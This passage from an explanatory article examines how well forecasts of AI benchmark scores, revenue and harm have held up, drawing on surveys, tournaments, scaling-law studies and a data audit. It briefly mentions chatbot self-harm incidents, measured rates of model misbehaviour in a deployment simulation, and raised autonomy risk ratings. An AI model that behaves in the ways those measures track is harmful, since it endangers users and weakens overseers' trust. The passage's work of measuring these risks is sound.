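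Developers would also have to publish how much people use each version of a model and what they use it for. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% made the self-harm estimate possible, but Google had released nothing comparable for its Gemini chatbot by May 2026.

Finally, developers would have to store their test results with an outside body before each release, and also store the results for models they decide not to release. Nobody could then adjust a forecast after an incident, and researchers could calculate u instead of guessing it. They could also learn from models that one company releases and another would have held back.

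With all of this, the check would be simple. Suppose a stored test predicts two harmful events per million uses, people use the model 500 million times, and 1% of harmful events get reported. We should then expect 1,000 harmful events and ten reports. If 30 reports arrive, the forecast was too low by a factor of about three. But if nobody knows the reporting share, it might have been 3%, and the forecast might have been right.

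The check would still need many incidents. If a new model caused half as much harm as the last one, with equal use and reporting, researchers would need about 46 reported incidents with the old model and 23 with the new to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The AI Incident Database had six individual cases of chatbots and self-harm for all of 2025, spread across several companies' products. Near misses are usually more common than accidents, so including them would help researchers collect enough cases sooner.

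## Whether forecasts of AI test results come true

Harm from AI can take months to come to light, but new test scores appear every few weeks, so anyone can predict next year's best score and find out fairly soon how accurate the prediction was. Several groups now collect such predictions, and checking their accuracy may help us learn about the tests as well as the forecasters.

Scores on an erratic test are hard to predict. On LiveMCPBench, one model's repeated runs had a standard deviation of 5.4 points, so even someone who knew the model's true mean score would miss the score of a single run by about 4 points on average. Scores are even harder to predict when a test's makers keep changing its tasks. Accurate forecasts are therefore some evidence that a test is stable. Forecast accuracy can fall as well as rise, and nobody can adjust a registered forecast after seeing the result.

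### Scoring a forecast

For AI benchmarks, "no change" is a weak reference for a skill score, because hardly anyone expects results to stay the same. A trend line is harder to beat. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rose from 30% to 45% last year, so extending the trend gives 60% this year. Someone forecasts 66%, and the outcome is 70%. The forecast was off by 4 points, the trend line by 10 and "no change" by 25, so the forecast's skill is 0.84 against "no change" but only 0.6 against the trend line.

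Many forecasters also give a range. If they are well calibrated, about 80% of their 80% intervals contain the outcome. But a very wide range can easily contain the outcome. In February 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues) predicted when AI agents would match experts on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems. Its 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. An agent had passed that mark by the end of 2025, but a range of nearly eight years was little help for planning.

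### The tournament of 2022

In 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests) took part in a tournament about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their answers with the 38 outcomes known so far. They gave these probabilities to four results that AI systems went on to achieve:

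| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (long reading passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results were not independent, since faster progress in AI would raise all four scores together. The superforecasters' figures imply a probability of 3 in 100,000 for the whole set if the results were independent, and 2.3% if they were as closely linked as possible. The superforecasters' record on AI is still poor, but it is closer to one large mistake than to four.

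The 38 questions also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons. Across all of them, individual forecasters failed to beat either "no change" or a trend line. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat "no change", and none that it beat the trend line.

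### The survey for 2025

The AI 2025 survey asked for the best score on each of five benchmarks by the end of that year. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). Epoch AI later set the median forecasts against the outcomes. The last column gives the skill of each median against "no change":

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Outcome | Skill |
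|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.73 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code an agent starts with and 1 matches a strong expert solution. On the other four benchmarks, the median forecast was off by 10 points on average, while scores rose by 40. These forecasts were good, and much better than the tournament's, although the respondents were predicting only a year ahead.

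Some of these forecasts were less accurate than they look. The near-perfect 40% forecast for FrontierMath combined two groups that were both wrong. Midway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. Respondents who answered before the announcement guessed about 30 points too low, and those who answered after it guessed about 10 points too high.

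Epoch first reported the OSWorld outcome as 66.3% in its comparison of forecasts with results. A later correction to 72.6% doubled the forecasters' measured error. OSWorld's makers also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, after respondents had made their forecasts.

The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, by 20 points. Epoch found that many respondents had not extrapolated the trend, or had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. Respondents also started from an outdated figure, because the organisers gave the best score as 35%, unaware that the US government's AI safety institute had already measured 45%. The outcome is uncertain too. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks it was run on, out of 40 in the benchmark, and a test that small has a standard error of about 6 points.

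Respondents could add 80% intervals to their forecasts. Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these intervals contained the outcome, ranging from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. The average is very close to the 80% expected from good calibration, but all the intervals for a benchmark were checked against the same outcome, including 149 for RE-Bench. The survey therefore tested calibration on only five outcomes, which is too few to show whether respondents were well calibrated or lucky.

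Forecasts also depend on who is asked. AI Digest recruited mostly through its own newsletter and social media, and half the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. A year later, a different group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel of researchers, economists and superforecasters, made forecasts that were too low for the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. In November and December 2025, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader of the article pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so the 2026 and 2030 forecasts differed by only about three right answers.

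### What is known about 2026

A second survey covers benchmark scores, company revenues, public opinion and uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up people's work. Entries closed on 25 January 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The outcomes depend on where things stand at the end of December, so nobody can score the survey yet. But other people's forecasts for the same date give an early impression:

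| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Made in | Median | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR 80% time horizon (expert panel) | April–May | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours on 8 May |
| METR 50% time horizon (Cotra) | January | 24 hours | About 12 hours in February |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (Cotra) | January | 169 | 166 for GPT-6 Astra |

The 80% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. It was 1.5 hours when the panel's survey opened. METR published a new figure three days before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In May, the time horizon had nearly reached the panel's forecast for the whole year.

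Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, came third in the 2025 survey. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she forecast a time horizon of 24 hours for 2026. By March she thought this was much too low and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it. If a later press report is right that GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a working week, or about 40 hours, the 24-hour forecast has already failed. Her forecast for the Epoch index looks close. The time horizon forecast looks worse partly because it is measured in hours. Going from Opus 4.5's horizon of just under 5 hours to 24 takes 2.3 doublings, and going to 40 takes 3.1, so a miss of 16 hours is less than one doubling.

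Cotra also named five tasks she gave AI an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones she gave a 20% chance. She checked them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had clearly completed two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably managed a third, making a simple visual novel. Of the harder tasks, it had arguably produced publishable mathematics but was nowhere near organising a wedding. She judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She used two AI models to help with the scoring, and she notes that tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI.

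Checking forecasts before their deadline gives a biased result, because it can show that a forecast was too low but not that it was too high. A score that passes a December forecast in May shows the forecast was too low, but a score still below it could reach it by December. The early misses therefore don't prove that forecasters were too cautious overall.

Forecasters had erred in the other direction the year before, overestimating progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year, but the best score was 74.5%. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, estimates in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on measurable quantities ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, averaged over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, largely because 7 of the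 15 concerned computing power. A few months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that AI coding agents had improved faster than it expected.

### Predicting scores from training compute

A forecaster can also use a formula. Developers have long known that a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls along a smooth curve as they increase training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it. They can fit the curve to small models and use it to predict the loss of a large one. But few people care about the loss, and benchmark scores are harder to predict this way.

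Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found a simple formula that worked:

−log(Q) = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and C is training compute. The researchers fit the constants A and α for each benchmark. Suppose a model scores 40% and α is 0.3. Ten times the compute halves −log(Q), which raises the score to 63%, and another tenfold increase raises it to 79%.

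The researchers fitted the formula to smaller models and used it to predict the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across 12 benchmarks, the predictions were off by 2 points on average and by 5.6 points at most, on GSM8K. They also report that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average result on a programming test using models with a thousandth of its compute, although results on individual problems did not always improve steadily.

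*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reported far less encouraging results after re-examining 46 tasks from an earlier study that had linked scores to loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear trend. Small changes in the set-up could alter the pattern. On one test of common sense, scores rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a smooth curve in another, which trained different models and offered a different number of answer choices.

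These results are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues trained a single family of models on only two data mixtures and tested them on popular benchmarks. When they fitted the formula, they left out models that scored less than 5 points above chance, because those scores were noisy. That is sensible for tracking a skill that models already have, but it excludes the low scores where sudden jumps begin. Early warning of a dangerous ability requires predictions for tasks that today's models cannot do at all.

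Work from 2026 does little to change these conclusions. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes predicting task scores reliably as a continuing challenge and tries to replace fixed formulas with a trained network. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that even models with a few million parameters follow scaling laws if researchers tune them rigorously, but warns against careless extrapolation.

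### What outsiders can predict

People outside the companies seldom know how much compute a new model used. Pimpale and colleagues therefore compared training compute with something everyone knows, the release date. They fitted each method to older models and used it to predict newer ones, a procedure called backtesting. Some methods went straight to the benchmark score. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, either the model's Chatbot Arena score or its position on a general factor. These were the typical errors for leading models, in percentage points:

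| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Arena score | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the general factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasts based on release date were more accurate on both indirect routes, perhaps because release date also reflects improvements in training methods. The backtests included few leading models, and some tested forecasts only two months ahead, so small differences in the table mean little.

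Their real forecasts are more informative, because they can be set beside those of the AI 2025 survey:

| Benchmark | Survey median | Formula, for January 2026 | Outcome at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |

The fitted curve was slightly closer than the hundreds of forecasters on two benchmarks and much worse on the third, RE-Bench. For RE-Bench it was based only on results from METR, which had made little effort to get the best out of the models. The forecasters did much better than a prediction of "no change", mostly because they knew that scores would keep rising quickly.

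The formula's forecasts also depended on which harness people would use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple harness and 62% with the best public one. The researchers therefore made two forecasts for January 2026, 54% with a simple harness and 87% with a better one. A forecast that doesn't specify the harness could be accurate or off by more than 30 points, depending on how someone runs the test.

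### Too few complete records

Costa tried to forecast when AI would reach certain milestones, but found that the public data could not support a forecast without strong extra assumptions. Relating compute to ability requires figures for both from the same systems. Of the 62 systems in Costa's record, 43 have an estimate of training compute and 26 have a METR time horizon, but only seven have both.

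All 35 downloadable systems have a compute estimate, but none has a time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 have no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. A line fitted to the seven complete records would therefore describe a few older models from companies that happened to disclose enough, and we could infer little from it about the newest ones.

The record also depends heavily on METR, which produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%). Costa calculates from each source's share that the "effective" number of sources is 1.85, which means the results are more concentrated than if two groups had each produced half.

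Costa, the sole author, selected the 62 systems partly because they suited the planned analysis, and describes the record as an audit sample rather than a census. This selection should have favoured systems with complete data, which makes the count of seven more striking. But an analysis built around METR's time horizon will contain many METR results, so 73% probably overstates the concentration in AI evaluation as a whole. The 52 METR results also appear to be two time horizons, at 50% and 80%, for each of 26 systems. Counting each system once would lower METR's share to about 58%.

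Costa's proposed remedy includes frozen backtests, in which forecasters fix their method in advance, keep it when the benchmark changes, and then count how often their intervals contained the outcome. Most published intervals allow for scatter around the trend but not for a new version of the test, and METR's last version change alone shortened the apparent doubling time by a fifth.

### Easy to forecast and still wrong

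Forecasts of test scores can be accurate even when the scores don't track ability. If the answers to a mathematics test leaked steadily into training data, the best score could rise five points every six months without any model getting better at mathematics. A trend line would forecast those scores almost perfectly. Scores on a saturated benchmark are even easier to forecast, because predicting no change is enough.

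A test can be good even if its results are hard to forecast. Results on FrontierMath surprised forecasters in December 2024 largely because AI had suddenly become much better at mathematics.

Companies also work towards particular scores. Epoch notes that some people's job is to raise results on SWE-bench Verified, so forecasting that score partly means forecasting how hard they will try. The accuracy of a forecast therefore depends on the forecasters, the pace of AI progress and the companies' priorities, as well as the quality of the test.

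The AI 2025 survey asked about AI's consequences as well as its test scores. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the outcome was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the 80% intervals included the actual figure. Cotra overestimated most of the benchmark scores but also underestimated revenue, which she expected to be about $17 billion.

How bad this was depends on the scale. In dollars, the median forecast has a skill of 0.44 against "no change", worse than on any of the benchmarks. On a logarithmic scale, which measures growth, its skill is about 0.66, within the range of the benchmark results. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was also out of date, and Epoch thinks the true figure was about $6.4 billion.

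Extrapolating past revenue growth would have been more accurate than the median forecast. The survey's background notes listed OpenAI's revenue as $1.6 billion in December 2023 and $3.6 billion in August 2024, and Anthropic's as $0.1 billion in September 2023 and about $1 billion at the end of 2024. If both companies had kept growing at those rates, their combined revenue would have reached about $25 billion by December 2025. Measured against that extrapolation, the median forecast has a skill of about −1.5. The result depends on the starting months, and anyone doing this calculation now already knows the outcome, but the respondents had these figures available.

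The forecasters did worse on public concern. They expected the share of Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.45% to 2%, but it rose to only 0.625%. A forecast of no change would have had about one-eighth of the error. They also gave a 60% probability that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for hacking, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. The average squared error of those probabilities is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time, though three questions are a very small sample.

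Even a perfect test of ability would predict revenue and public concern only roughly, because revenue also depends on prices and marketing, and public concern on the news. These results therefore don't prove that the benchmarks were poor. But success at forecasting benchmark scores does not guarantee that the forecasters, or the benchmarks, could predict what AI would do in the world.

### A fairer test

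A better indicator would be how much benchmark scores improve a forecast of something outside the benchmark, compared with simply extending its past trend. Suppose that software projects accepted 30%, 36% and 42% of the code changes written by the last three generations of a model. Extending that trend gives 48% for the next one. A forecaster who also looks at the new model's benchmark scores, which have jumped, predicts 53%. If projects accept 54%, the trend forecast is off by 6 points and the forecaster by 1, so the scores added a skill of 0.83 (1 minus the forecaster's error divided by the trend's error). If projects accept 49%, the errors are 1 and 4, and the skill is −3, which means that using the scores made the forecast worse.

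A single model is weak evidence either way, so evaluators would have to average the errors over many models and kinds of work before calculating the skill. They would also have to register both forecasts, and the rule for drawing the trend line, before each release. A test that is easy to predict but meaningless would show no skill, because it would not improve on the trend line. In a similar comparison, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 from OpenAI's deployment simulation had a skill of only about 0.05 when measured against the previous model's rates of misbehaviour.

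Checking a forecast also requires a good measurement of the outcome. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project still considered METR's time horizon the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives more weight to revenue and uplift, which are closer to what people want to know. But its estimates of uplift in coding speed range from 1.04–1.2 times in a METR study to 4 times in a survey of Anthropic's own staff. METR thinks its figure is too low because enthusiasts were less willing to take part. A forecast that AI would double programmers' speed would be much too high according to the METR study and much too low according to the survey.
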